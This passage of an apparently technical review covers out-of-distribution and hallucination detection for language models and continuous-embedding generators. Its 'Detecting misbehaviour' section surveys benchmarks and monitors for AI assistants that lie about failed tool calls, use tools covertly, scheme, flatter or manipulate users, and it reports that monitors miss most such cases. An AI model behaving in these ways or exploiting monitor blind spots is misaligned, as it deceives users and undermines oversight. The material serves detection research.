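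### Tests on decoder-only models

Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on decoder-only models too, but tested only models with separate encoders and decoders. Hofmann and colleagues ran a small test on Pythia-160M, a decoder-only model with 160 million parameters. They used its training data, a large and varied collection of English text called the Pile, as the reference set. They scored input texts rather than generated ones, so perplexity here reflects the likelihood of the input.

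| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | MD | kNN | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from the forum 4chan | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.393 | 0.880 |
| Companies' annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.594 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.706 | 0.918 |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.864 |
| Tweets | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.991 |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.653 | 0.867 |

Perplexity beat MD and kNN on every set except the annual reports, the reverse of the result on summaries. There are at least two likely reasons. The model didn't generate these texts, so their perplexity isn't low by construction. The reference set is also broad, and a single Gaussian fitted to something as varied as the Pile covers a large region of the space that includes many unfamiliar texts. On the 4chan posts MD was well below chance, so these posts tended to lie closer to the mean than ordinary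 Pile texts did.

Breadth can't be the full explanation, because kNN doesn't assume a single cluster and did slightly worse than MD. AP-OOD did much better with the same hidden states, which suggests that averaging over tokens removed some useful information. But its advantage over perplexity shrinks at a practical threshold, where it accepted 55.8% of the unfamiliar texts on average, compared with 59.3% for perplexity. On the 4chan posts, AP-OOD had a much higher AUROC than perplexity but accepted 88% of them, while perplexity accepted 73%.

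Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, and a larger model may represent unfamiliar texts differently. In the Gemma comparison from an earlier section, which used a more capable decoder-only model, MD worked best on the last token of a version fine-tuned for a narrow task. Averaging over the tokens of a general-purpose model may therefore be an especially bad case for MD.

### What counts as in-distribution for a web-trained model

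The experiments on summaries and translations have a clear reference set, because one collection supplied the training pairs. A reference set is harder to define for a large chatbot. Hofmann and colleagues note that companies keep their training data private, that the data is so broad that it is hard to find anything outside it, and that training happens in several stages with different data. The stages might include web pages first, then examples of good answers, then ratings of the model's own replies. A poem about tax law could be ordinary relative to the web pages but unusual relative to the example answers.

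The long-COVID articles are one of the clearer cases of unfamiliar text in the Pythia test, because the Pile dates from 2020, when the subject had barely emerged. The annual reports are a less clear case because companies write them in standard business English, which a model trained on varied text may predict more easily than most of its training data. Perplexity's below-chance performance on such texts could mean that the detector failed, or that the texts weren't unfamiliar in any way that matters.

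Background data is also harder to find when the reference set is itself a broad sample of the web. Web pages make a good background for BBC articles because the web contains BBC articles and much else, but hardly any collection is broader than a broad web sample. A background Gaussian fitted to a similar sample would nearly cancel the reference Gaussian.

A narrower reference set, such as the questions a hospital's chatbot is meant to answer, avoids most of these problems because the definition of "unfamiliar" no longer depends on the model's training data. Plain perplexity can't use such a reference set, because it depends on all of the model's training. A question about football would be out of place at the hospital but predictable to a model trained on thousands of match reports. To fit perplexity to the hospital's questions, someone would have to fine-tune a model on them, as Arora and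 colleagues did with GPT-2, while a distance score needs only a new set of stored states.

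## Whether distance from the training data predicts wrong outputs

A model can produce good outputs on inputs from a new source, as the translator did on the law texts. A distance score can therefore recognise new sources well but still be poor at predicting bad outputs.

In 2022, Ren and colleagues also tested how well their scores predicted output quality. Their goal was what they call selective generation, in which a system shows an output only when it is likely to be good.

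### How they measured quality

Ren and colleagues relied mainly on human raters to judge summaries. Automatic measures compare an output with a reference summary, and references differ in style between collections. BBC references are typically one sentence long, while CNN and *Daily Mail* references have several sentences.

Ren and colleagues had crowd workers rate the summariser's output for 100 texts from each of four collections. Three workers scored each summary from 1 to 5, considering whether it was informative, fluent and faithful to the text, and the researchers took the median. Divided by 5, these medians averaged 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN/Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit stories and 0.38 for the SAMSum chat dialogues. For translations, the researchers used BLEURT, a neural network that scores a translation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a human one.

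They then computed Kendall's τ (tau), which measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A pair of outputs is in the right order if the one with the higher distance or perplexity has the lower quality. Suppose three summaries have ratings of 5, 3 and 2 and distances of 1, 4 and 2. The first summary has the best rating and the smallest distance, so both pairs that include it are in the right order. The second and third summaries are in the wrong order, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Ratings on a five-point scale produce many ties, so this conversion is only approximate here.

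### Results on summaries

The table gives τ between each score and the human ratings. The support check is the separate model from the previous section that tests whether the article supports the summary.

| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Support check | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
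| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Output logistic regression | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Perplexity and output RMD, summed ranks | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and both RMDs, linear regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

On BBC articles, perplexity predicted quality moderately well, but output RMD hardly predicted it at all (τ = 0.053). With only 100 texts per collection, chance can easily produce a τ of 0.1 in either direction, so 0.053 is no evidence of a relationship. On the pooled texts, output RMD predicted quality better than perplexity did, with a τ of 0.385 compared with 0.300.

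Much of the pooled correlation comes from differences between the collections. About 75% of the possible pairs among the 400 texts combine two collections. Chat dialogues are far from BBC articles and get worse summaries, so any score that separates these two collections orders most dialogue-article pairs correctly, even if it can't rank one dialogue against another. The effect is clearest for input RMD, whose τ was 0.336 on the pooled texts but close to zero in three collections and 0.133 in the fourth.

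Within both the Reddit stories and the chat dialogues, output RMD predicted summary quality much better than perplexity did, so it did more than identify which collection a document came from. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries look unlike the human-written ones in the reference set. If so, the score partly reflected the quality of the summary itself, not just how unfamiliar the input was.

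Output logistic regression was the best output score for detecting CNN/Daily Mail articles as out-of-distribution, but it predicted quality poorly, with a lower pooled τ than perplexity. The support check was worse than chance at detecting these articles, yet it predicted quality about as well as output RMD.

### Combining distance with perplexity

Perplexity was most useful on familiar articles and output RMD on unfamiliar ones, so Ren and colleagues combined them in two ways. The simpler method ranks all outputs by each score, converts the ranks to percentiles and adds them. An output at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for output RMD gets 110. This method needs a batch of outputs to rank against but no quality labels. The other method is a linear regression on perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. They trained it on 10% of the data to predict an automatic quality score based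 on the words an output shares with its reference summary. The two methods did about equally well on the pooled texts.

To simulate selective generation, they withheld the outputs with the worst scores and averaged the quality of the rest. The combined scores gave the highest average at almost every withholding rate. Summaries of Reddit stories and chat dialogues were withheld first, while most summaries of BBC and CNN/Daily Mail articles were kept until more than 30% of all outputs had been withheld.

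### Weaker results on translation

The next table gives τ between each score and BLEURT for some of the translation sets. "All" pools the held-out training sentences with the nine unfamiliar sets.

| Score | Held-out sentences | Law | Koran | IT | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.286 |
| Input RMD | 0.147 | 0.197 | −0.071 | −0.060 | 0.195 |
| Output RMD | 0.086 | 0.135 | −0.077 | −0.056 | 0.170 |
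| Perplexity and input RMD, summed ranks | 0.321 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.361 |

RMD alone was worse than perplexity even on the pooled sentences. One reason is that unfamiliar sentences weren't always harder to translate. Input RMD distinguished the 2014 news set from familiar sentences with an AUROC of 0.798, but the model's translations of that news scored higher on BLEURT, averaging 0.731 compared with 0.674 for the held-out sentences. When Ren and colleagues simulated selective generation, distance did better than perplexity only if the system withheld more than about 65% of its translations.

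Adding RMD to perplexity raised the pooled τ from 0.286 to 0.361 but lowered it within the Koran and IT sets. The combination is therefore most useful to a service that receives texts from many sources. If all the inputs come from one unfamiliar source, it can do worse than perplexity alone, because there are no differences between sources for distance to measure.

### Ambiguity and lack of training data

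Ren and colleagues explain why combining the scores helps by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity, as when an article has several equally good summaries. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but can't remove aleatoric uncertainty. In their account, perplexity estimates aleatoric uncertainty and distance estimates epistemic uncertainty.

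Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give a standard formal version. Imagine many models that fit the training data about equally well, and average their predictions. Then

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between the models.

The average entropy is the aleatoric part and the disagreement is the epistemic part. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If every model gives each answer a probability of one half, the total entropy is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If half the models give one answer a probability of 1 and the rest give the other answer a probability of 1, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

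Perplexity and distance match these two parts only loosely. Perplexity comes from a single model, so it can't separate ambiguity from disagreement. It also responds to some unfamiliar inputs, such as Reddit stories, so it probably doesn't measure ambiguity alone.

Using distance as a proxy for disagreement assumes that models disagree where they have few training examples. But the translator did well on the 2014 news even though that text was far from the training data. A model can also lack a fact about a familiar subject. For example, a question about a minor footballer's birthplace resembles thousands of others in the training data, even if the answer never appeared there.

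### Hallucinations in large language models

Kang and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is closely tied to hallucination, the production of false or unsupported claims. If distance measures epistemic uncertainty well, it should help detect hallucinations.

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 scores on three open chat models, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and the distance scores did poorly. The four tasks were answering from supplied documents, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and refusing questions about things that don't exist. MD and RMD were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and a robust variant was among the five worst in seven.

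One possible reason is that a model's false claims may not look unusual in its hidden states. The set-up may also have contributed. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distance scores on 1,000 training examples per task, too few to determine a full covariance matrix for hidden states with several thousand dimensions. They also mention the layer, the reference data and the background data as possible factors. The result is a good reason to test these scores before using them, but it doesn't show that the hidden states lack information about hallucinations.

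No other score was reliable everywhere. For a given model, the rankings of the scores on different tasks were only weakly correlated, with an average τ of 0.09 to 0.13. When the larger Llama model answered from supplied documents, counting the tokens in a response detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty scores. That model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Distance can also vary with length, so a distance score that seems to detect hallucinations needs to be compared with a token count.

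A different reference set might help. The token-level Mahalanobis method from the section on pooling uses high-quality responses as its reference, so it measures distance from good answers instead of from everything the model tends to write. However, someone has to judge which responses are good, and a wrong answer in ordinary wording could still lie close to the good ones.

### Confidence scores borrowed from OOD detection

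*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of each token as classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. The model's output layer holds a weight vector w for each token. A token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, is the dot product of w with the final hidden state z, plus a constant in some models.

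Liu and colleagues adapt two scores from OOD detection. Here, *a* is the token with the highest logit and *μ* is the mean hidden state over the training data.

- NCI measures how closely the state points along the weight vector of the top token: w_a·(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖.
- fDBD estimates how far the state would have to move before another token b overtook a: (logit of a − logit of b) / ‖w_a − w_b‖. It averages this over the alternatives and divides by ‖z − μ‖.

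They average each score over the tokens of a response and flag the response if the result is low.

Since a large model's training data is rarely available, they replace μ with the point where the logits differ least. If the output layer has no bias terms, this point is the origin, and NCI becomes the top logit divided by the length of z. Suppose z is (3, 4), the top token's weights are (1, 1) and the only other token's are (1, 0). The logits are then 7 and 3, and z has length 5, so NCI is 7/5 = 1.4 and fDBD is (7 − 3)/(1 × 5) = 0.8.

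Although these scores come from OOD detection, they measure how strongly the model favours its top token, not distance from the training data. They don't require normalised probabilities but do need the output layer's weights, so they can't be used with a generator that has no layer for scoring a fixed vocabulary.

In one test, Liu and colleagues estimated μ from the training questions of CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, instead of setting it to the origin. This lowered the AUROC of NCI on CSQA from 0.661 to 0.628, slightly below perplexity at 0.632. The estimate may have hurt because one set of questions represents the model's full training data poorly.

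The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, first with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and then with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. GSM8K and AQuA contain mathematical word problems. Liu and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination.

| Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 / 0.619 | 0.696 / 0.715 | 0.729 / 0.717 |
| NCI | 0.661 / 0.716 | 0.763 / 0.758 | 0.744 / 0.782 |
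| fDBD | 0.692 / 0.725 | 0.764 / 0.772 | 0.762 / 0.782 |
| Chain-of-Embedding | 0.588 / 0.669 | 0.607 / 0.755 | 0.626 / 0.720 |

Both adapted scores, fDBD and NCI, beat perplexity in all six comparisons, though some gains are small and AQuA has only 254 questions. Liu and colleagues used a subset of the training questions to choose how many alternatives to include in fDBD. Including the whole vocabulary lowered its AUROC by at most about 0.01. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, fDBD still beat perplexity on all three datasets, while NCI fell slightly below it on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues caution that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

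Chain-of-Embedding, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, tracks how a response's hidden states change from layer to layer. It did worse than perplexity on all three datasets with Llama, but better on all three with Qwen.

The methods also differ in the data and access they require:

| Method | Reference set | Quality labels | Access to the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD and RMD | Yes | No | No |
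| Perplexity and RMD, summed ranks | Yes | No | Token probabilities |
| Perplexity and RMD, linear regression | Yes | Automatic scores for 10% of the data | Token probabilities |
| Token-level MD | High-quality responses | To choose those responses | No |
| NCI | No | No | Weights and logits |
| fDBD | No | Only to tune the number of alternatives | Weights and logits |
| Chain-of-Embedding | No | No | No |

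### Detecting misbehaviour

An output can also be wrong because the model deceives or manipulates the user. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that MD on hidden states was the strongest baseline overall on MAAD, a benchmark of such behaviour that covers seven kinds of failure. MAAD may be another name for MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), which also covers seven kinds, but this is unconfirmed.

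*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, the source of the earlier Gemma comparison, introduced MOOD. It is hard to find a failure that an existing safety monitor has never seen, so the researchers trained their own monitors on a restricted set. This set includes about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and it excludes the seven failures used for testing. In four of the test sets the prompts themselves are unusual:

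- jailbreaks, which trick a model into harmful compliance
- false claims about missing or failed tools
- hidden tool use
- insecure code

In the other three, the prompts are ordinary and only the responses are abnormal, because the assistant schemes, flatters the user excessively or tries to control them. A score computed from the prompt alone can't detect these responses.

Distance from the training data might help catch the mistakes of a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. In one example, the assistant's calls to outside tools always succeed in the training data, and those conversations are labelled safe, so the guard model may have learned that tool calls are harmless. In a test conversation, a call fails and the assistant claims that it worked. The guard model may classify this conversation as safe, but an OOD detector can still flag it because the error message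 is new.

The researchers set a threshold that rarely flagged familiar safe conversations, then measured recall, the share of bad conversations flagged. The guard model alone had an average recall of 39%, and adding MD and perplexity raised it to 45%. This gain was larger than the gain from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, but the combination still missed more than half of the bad conversations. It also requires labelled unsafe conversations for the guard model and token probabilities for perplexity.

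Because the threshold depends only on familiar conversations, it doesn't limit false alarms on unusual but harmless ones. MOOD includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure these false alarms.

Work on mechanistic anomaly detection compares a model's internal states on new inputs with its states on trusted examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) does this by fitting Mahalanobis distance to the trusted states at each layer. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that such methods don't reliably detect. In its tests on Llama 3.1, a normalizing flow fitted to the hidden states performed almost exactly as well as Mahalanobis distance, so a more flexible density model did not solve the problem.

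## What continuous-embedding generators compute at each step

Continuous-embedding generators, which produce vectors and then decode them into tokens, differ in whether they also compute token probabilities. Some never compare the possible next tokens before producing a vector. Others compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step, including one that keeps an ordinary next-token predictor.

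### CALM: one vector for four tokens

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, October 2025) introduced CALM to save computation. An ordinary model runs its whole network to produce each token, and a token from a vocabulary of 32,768 carries at most 15 bits of information. A vocabulary of all four-token phrases would have about 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to score. CALM instead represents four tokens as a single vector, so its main network runs a quarter as often.

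Each step of generation has five parts:

1. A small network compresses the embeddings of the previous four tokens into one input.
2. A transformer reads this input along with the earlier ones and computes a hidden state, the backbone state h.
3. A small generative head takes h and a list of random numbers, and computes a 128-dimensional vector z. This is the emitted vector.
4. A decoder computes scores for every vocabulary token at each of four positions, and the system takes the highest-scoring token at each.
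5. These four tokens become the input to the next step.

The decoder is half of an autoencoder that Shao and colleagues trained beforehand. The encoder maps four tokens to a vector, and the decoder is trained to recover the tokens from it. Ten dimensions were enough to recover over 99.9% of tokens, but a small error in such a vector could produce completely unrelated text. The researchers therefore used 128 dimensions and added random noise to the vectors during training, with a standard deviation that settled at about 0.3 per coordinate. The decoder still recovered over 99.9% of tokens.

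The encoder reads each group of four tokens without the surrounding text, so a phrase such as "the bank was closed" gets the same average vector in an article about flooding as in one about finance. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their training prioritises recovering the tokens accurately over capturing meaning, so two nearby vectors may not represent similar phrases. The backbone state, however, depends on the whole text so far.

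### The energy score

The head needs a training objective that doesn't involve probabilities. Shao and colleagues use the energy score, which compares samples from the head with the vector for the real text. For a predicted distribution P and a true vector y, it is

S(P, y) = E‖x′ − x″‖ − 2 E‖x − y‖,

where x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from P, and E means the average over samples. Higher is better. The second term rewards samples that are close to the true vector. The first rewards samples that differ from each other, so the head doesn't learn to produce the same compromise every time.

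Suppose the vector has one coordinate, and the real text continues with 0 or 1 equally often. A head that always outputs 0.5 scores 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1. A head that always outputs 0 also averages −1, because it is right half the time and off by 1 the other half. A head that outputs 0 and 1 equally often scores 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, because its samples are on average 0.5 apart and 0.5 from the true value. Every other head averages a lower score, because only the true distribution maximizes the average energy score.

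This property would disappear if the formula used squared distances, because the terms for the spread of the samples would cancel and the score would depend only on their mean. In the example, the head that always outputs 0.5 would score as well as the correct one. Shao and colleagues tried squared distances, and the model failed completely.

In training, these generators draw eight samples from the head at each step and compare them with 100 vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution for the real tokens.

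### Why CALM has no likelihood

CALM's head computes a vector z = g(h, ε) from the backbone state h and random numbers ε. It produces only samples, which are all the energy score requires. Computing the density at a particular z would require finding every ε that leads to z and adding up their contributions. This is easy for a normalizing flow because its function is invertible, but g is not constrained to be invertible. Perplexity can't be computed for CALM without a density for the vectors.

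A model with continuous outputs can still provide a density. GIVT, an image model from 2023, outputs a Gaussian mixture, whose density can be computed from a formula. Shao and colleagues consider such mixtures too limited for complex distributions. CALM instead uses a more flexible head that needs only one pass per vector but provides no density.

CALM's decoder computes token logits, which a softmax would turn into token probabilities given a vector that the head has already produced. Suppose a prompt ends with "The meeting is on", and the head produces a vector for a phrase with "Monday" half the time and "Friday" the other half. The decoder will give the tokens of either phrase probabilities close to 1, because the head's random draw has already determined the day. Low decoder probabilities might reveal a malformed vector that doesn't clearly match any four tokens, but they don't measure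 how likely the model was to choose a given phrase.

### Estimating probabilities from repeated draws

Repeated sampling can partly replace the missing probabilities. The transformer runs once per step, and the head and decoder can then run many times with different random numbers. The head has only about 10% of the model's parameters, so extra draws take little compute. If 90 of 100 draws decode to the same four tokens, the model's probability for that phrase is about 0.9.

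Shao and colleagues use this idea to evaluate CALM. The Brier score of a prediction P for a true outcome y is

2P(y) − the sum of P(x)² over all outcomes x.

P(y) is the chance that a draw matches the true text, and the sum is the chance that two independent draws match each other. Two draws are therefore enough for an unbiased estimate, which adds 1 for each draw that equals y and subtracts 1 if the draws equal each other. BrierLM combines these scores for sequences of one to four tokens on a scale up to 100. On ordinary transformers, it had a correlation of −0.966 with cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability per token.

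By this measure, a CALM model with 371 million parameters scored 5.72, slightly below the 6.05 of an ordinary transformer with 281 million, but took 44% less computation to train.

The close match with cross-entropy is for averages over a whole test set. For a single text, rare phrases are a problem. If each of four tokens has a probability of 0.1, the phrase has a probability of 0.0001, and 100 draws will miss it 99% of the time. The estimated probability is then 0, which has no logarithm, so it can't be used to compute perplexity. Repeated draws show how varied the model's continuations are better than they show how improbable a given text is.

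### What CALM feeds back

The transformer receives only the decoded tokens, not the emitted vector. Shao and colleagues tried feeding back the vector instead of the tokens in a smaller model, and BrierLM fell from 4.70 to 3.25. Feeding back both gave 4.40. They suggest that the transformer has trouble extracting the meaning from such a compact vector.

This limits what a monitor can infer from an unusual emitted vector. If two vectors decode to the same four tokens, the next backbone state is the same for both, so whatever makes one of them unusual has no effect on the rest of the text.

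*Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) also feeds back the decoded token, but it predicts one vector per token and has no autoencoder. The system picks the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest to the predicted vector, then uses that embedding as the next input. Training combines squared error with a contrastive loss, which favours the right token's embedding over a sample of others. Applying a softmax to the similarities between the predicted vector and all the embeddings would give each token a probability, but this training doesn't ensure that those probabilities are accurate.

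### ELF: tokens only at the end

CALM writes from left to right, while ELF, from May 2026, works on all the tokens of a text at once. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ELF*, use a pre-trained encoder to turn each training text into a sequence of embeddings x, one per token. They mix these with Gaussian noise ε,

z_t = t x + (1 − t) ε,

and train a network to predict x from the mixture. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean text.

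ELF generates text by starting from a noise vector and moving the current vector z_t towards its prediction x̂ at a velocity of (x̂ − z_t)/(1 − t). If a coordinate is 0.2 at t = 0.5 and its predicted value is 1, the velocity is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a time step of 0.1 moves the coordinate to 0.36. Hu and colleagues used between 32 and 1,024 steps in their main comparisons. After the last step, the same network runs once more in a decoding mode to compute token logits. Like the logits of CALM's decoder, these mainly concern how to convert finished vectors into tokens.

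One could in principle compute a density by following the path back to noise, as Järve and colleagues did for hidden states, but it would be a density for the embeddings rather than a probability for the tokens. Hu and colleagues don't report a perplexity based on ELF's own likelihoods, noting that this can require additional training. They report a perplexity of 24 that a separate model, GPT-2 Large, assigned to texts ELF had generated, so it measures the quality of the writing rather than ELF's confidence in it.

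### LangFlow: token probabilities at every step

A month before ELF, *LangFlow* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) described a model that also removes noise from embeddings but predicts tokens at each step. It uses the noisy embeddings to compute the probability of every vocabulary token at every position. It then averages the tokens' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, and moves each position's noisy embedding towards its average. If only two tokens are possible, with embeddings of 1 and −1 and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the average is 0.5. Training uses cross-entropy, as in ordinary language models.

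The meaning of these probabilities changes during generation. At the start, the noise contains no information about the text, so the probabilities reflect what the model expects at each position. Near the end, the embeddings almost determine the tokens, so high probabilities are hardly more informative than those from CALM's decoder.

Multiplying the probabilities for each position from one step doesn't give the likelihood of a text either. Suppose a place name is "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. At the first step, "New" and "Los" each have probability 0.5 in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" each have probability 0.5 in the second. The product for "New Angeles" is 0.25, although its true probability is 0.

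Chen, Liang and colleagues instead derive a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a text with L tokens and D-dimensional embeddings:

log P(text) ≥ the average of [LD/2 − ‖z_b‖²/(2σ_b²) + Σ log p(tokenᵢ | z_a) − ∫ (α/2) ∇·ẑ dγ].

Here z_a is a slightly noisy version of the text's embeddings, and z_b is the end of the path from z_a back to almost pure noise with standard deviation σ_b. The second term measures how plausible z_b is as noise, and the sum measures how well the model recovers the tokens from z_a. The integral runs over the noise level γ and accounts for how the path stretches or compresses space. Inside the integral, ẑ is the model's prediction of the clean embeddings, ∇·ẑ is the rate at which that prediction expands space, and α is the weight of the clean embeddings in the mixture. Computing the integral takes many runs of the network, and the result is only a bound.

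Ollu and Komodakis (2026), in *Denoising Hierarchical Representations*, point out that predicting tokens slows LangFlow down because its output layer must be as wide as the vocabulary, whereas ELF can use a smaller one. They build on CoBit, which represents each token as a string of bits and needs an even smaller output layer. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error for a bit is the probability that it is 1, so a model of this kind might still provide probabilities, though for bits instead of tokens.

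### Lafa: a next-token predictor in the same network

Chavan, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Large Flow Language Models* that a model with a full vocabulary output can still be fast. Their October 2026 system, Lafa, comes in sizes up to 8 billion parameters. They built it by further training existing Qwen models to remove noise from a block of 4, 8 or 16 token embeddings at a time, given the preceding text.

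The training loss combines cross-entropy for the denoised tokens, squared error for their embeddings, and ordinary next-token cross-entropy on the preceding text. Lafa therefore computes token probabilities at every denoising step and can still generate text one token at a time. In that mode, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 60.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 58.4% for a Qwen model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same data in the ordinary way.

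In its fast mode, Lafa drafts a block in one denoising step, and its next-token predictor then checks the draft from left to right. Lafa keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, so the final text is the same as if the predictor had generated it alone, always choosing the most probable token. With blocks of 16 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter version was 2.54 times as fast as the ordinary fine-tuned model, with about the same accuracy.

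Lafa's next-token predictor can therefore compute exact perplexity for prompts and outputs, as any decoder-only model can. When Lafa generates by denoising alone, the predictor can still score the finished text, but that score is not the probability that the denoising process would produce it.

### Continuous thoughts followed by ordinary tokens

Some models use continuous vectors only for intermediate reasoning. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, which feeds its last hidden state back as the next input for several steps without choosing a token. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write this as

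h_t = F(x, e₁, …, e_t), e_{t+1} = g(h_t),

where x is the prompt, F is the transformer and h_t is the hidden state, or "latent thought". The function g either leaves the state unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After K such steps, the model writes its answer y in ordinary tokens:

p(y | x, e₁, …, e_K) = the product of p(y_m | x, e₁, …, e_K, y₁, …, y_{m−1}) over all tokens m.

The likelihood of the answer is exact because the thoughts are not sampled randomly. The same prompt always leads to the same thoughts, so repeated sampling varies only the answer.

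The Coconut paper treats the next-token distribution as undefined during the thoughts, because the thoughts aren't meant to correspond to words. Passing a thought through the output layer still gives token probabilities, but they are hard to interpret. Aswal and colleagues examined these readouts in Coconut and in CODI, which *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes as learning to match some hidden states of a model that reasons in words. They found that control models without the feedback loop produced readout patterns similar to those that earlier studies had taken as evidence of particular reasoning processes.

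The thoughts also mattered more for some tasks than for others. In a small model based on GPT-2, removing Coconut's thoughts lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.7% to 7.7% but barely changed it on a task about following links in a graph (98.0% compared with 97.8%). An unusual thought may therefore have little to do with the answer.

Other methods keep token probabilities while reasoning in vectors. Soft Thinking, a comparison method in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), feeds back an average of the vocabulary's embeddings weighted by the next-token probabilities, so the model has to compute these probabilities at every reasoning step.

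### One vector per sentence

Large Concept Models predict a vector for each sentence. According to Shao and colleagues, an autoencoder called SONAR converts between sentences and vectors, and a diffusion process generates each new vector. For a 500-token text with 20 sentences, the model would generate 20 vectors, compared with 125 in CALM and 500 in ELF. Any token probabilities in the decoder would concern how to word a given sentence vector, much as in CALM. Repeated draws take more computation than in CALM because each requires many diffusion steps. Shao and colleagues, who argue for a competing design, also call SONAR computationally heavy and fragile.

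### The signals available to a monitor

The table lists what each design makes available. "In principle" marks a likelihood that the mathematics allows but these sources don't report. The table also shows whether a design can draw repeated samples without running the main network again. All the designs compute backbone states, which a distance score can use even where token probabilities are missing.

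| Design | Token probabilities | Sequence likelihood | Backbone states | Emitted vectors | Cheap repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | Only for decoding a given vector | None | One per four tokens | One per four tokens | Yes |
| Projected Autoregression | None, only similarity to token embeddings | None | One per token | One per token | No |
| ELF | Only at the final step | By integration in principle, for embeddings | At every denoising step | One per token | No |
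| LangFlow | At every denoising step | Lower bound, by integration | At every denoising step | One per token | No |
| Lafa | At every denoising step, and from the next-token predictor | Exact, from the next-token predictor | At every denoising step, and for the preceding text | One per token | For the next token |
| Coconut | For the answer, not the thoughts | Exact, for the answer | One per thought or token | The thoughts, which are backbone states | For the next answer token |
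| Large Concept Models | Only for decoding a given vector, if at all | By integration in principle, for sentence vectors | At least one per sentence | One per sentence | No |

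## Applying distance scores to continuous-embedding generators

A search of papers published since June 2025 found no test of Mahalanobis distance (MD), nearest-neighbour distance or a fitted density on a language model that generates continuous vectors, but the search was limited and one may exist. The closest matches on text were *TRE* (2026) and *DeMTS* (2026), which aim to detect hallucinations in models that refine a whole response over several denoising steps. Those models work on tokens, and both detectors depend on token probabilities. *TRE* adds up the entropy of the tokens the model settles at each step, with more weight on later steps, where hallucinated responses stand out most. *DeMTS* trains a classifier on the uncertainty at every position and step. Neither method would work on CALM or ELF, which compute token probabilities only after producing their vectors.

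We can therefore only infer from the models' design how distance scores would behave on these generators. The most closely related experiments involve robots and a model that reasons in vectors before it answers in words.

### Prompt and backbone states

Distance scores are most likely to carry over to continuous-embedding generators when they are computed on the main transformer's hidden states as it reads the prompt, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the model later does with those states. CALM's transformer reads ordinary tokens and computes one state for every four, so a 200-token prompt gives 50 states. One can average these states and score the result with MD, as Hofmann and colleagues did for ordinary transformers, but this is still untested on continuous-embedding generators.

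CALM divides text into fixed groups of four tokens, so one extra token before a sentence moves every group boundary in the sentence and changes the states. A varied reference set will contain common phrases in all four alignments. But if every reference prompt begins with the same instruction, adding a single token to that instruction could make ordinary prompts look unfamiliar.

The choice of reference set matters as much as before. Shao and colleagues trained CALM on a version of the Pile, the broad collection also used to train Pythia-160M. With the Pile as the reference set, MD on Pythia-160M's averaged states reached an AUROC of only 0.678. CALM would probably have the same difficulty, so a narrower reference set, such as a hospital's questions, looks more promising. The largest CALM model has 2,560-dimensional states, whose covariance matrix contains about 3.3 million distinct numbers,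 so a detector fitted to a few thousand prompts would need shrinkage.

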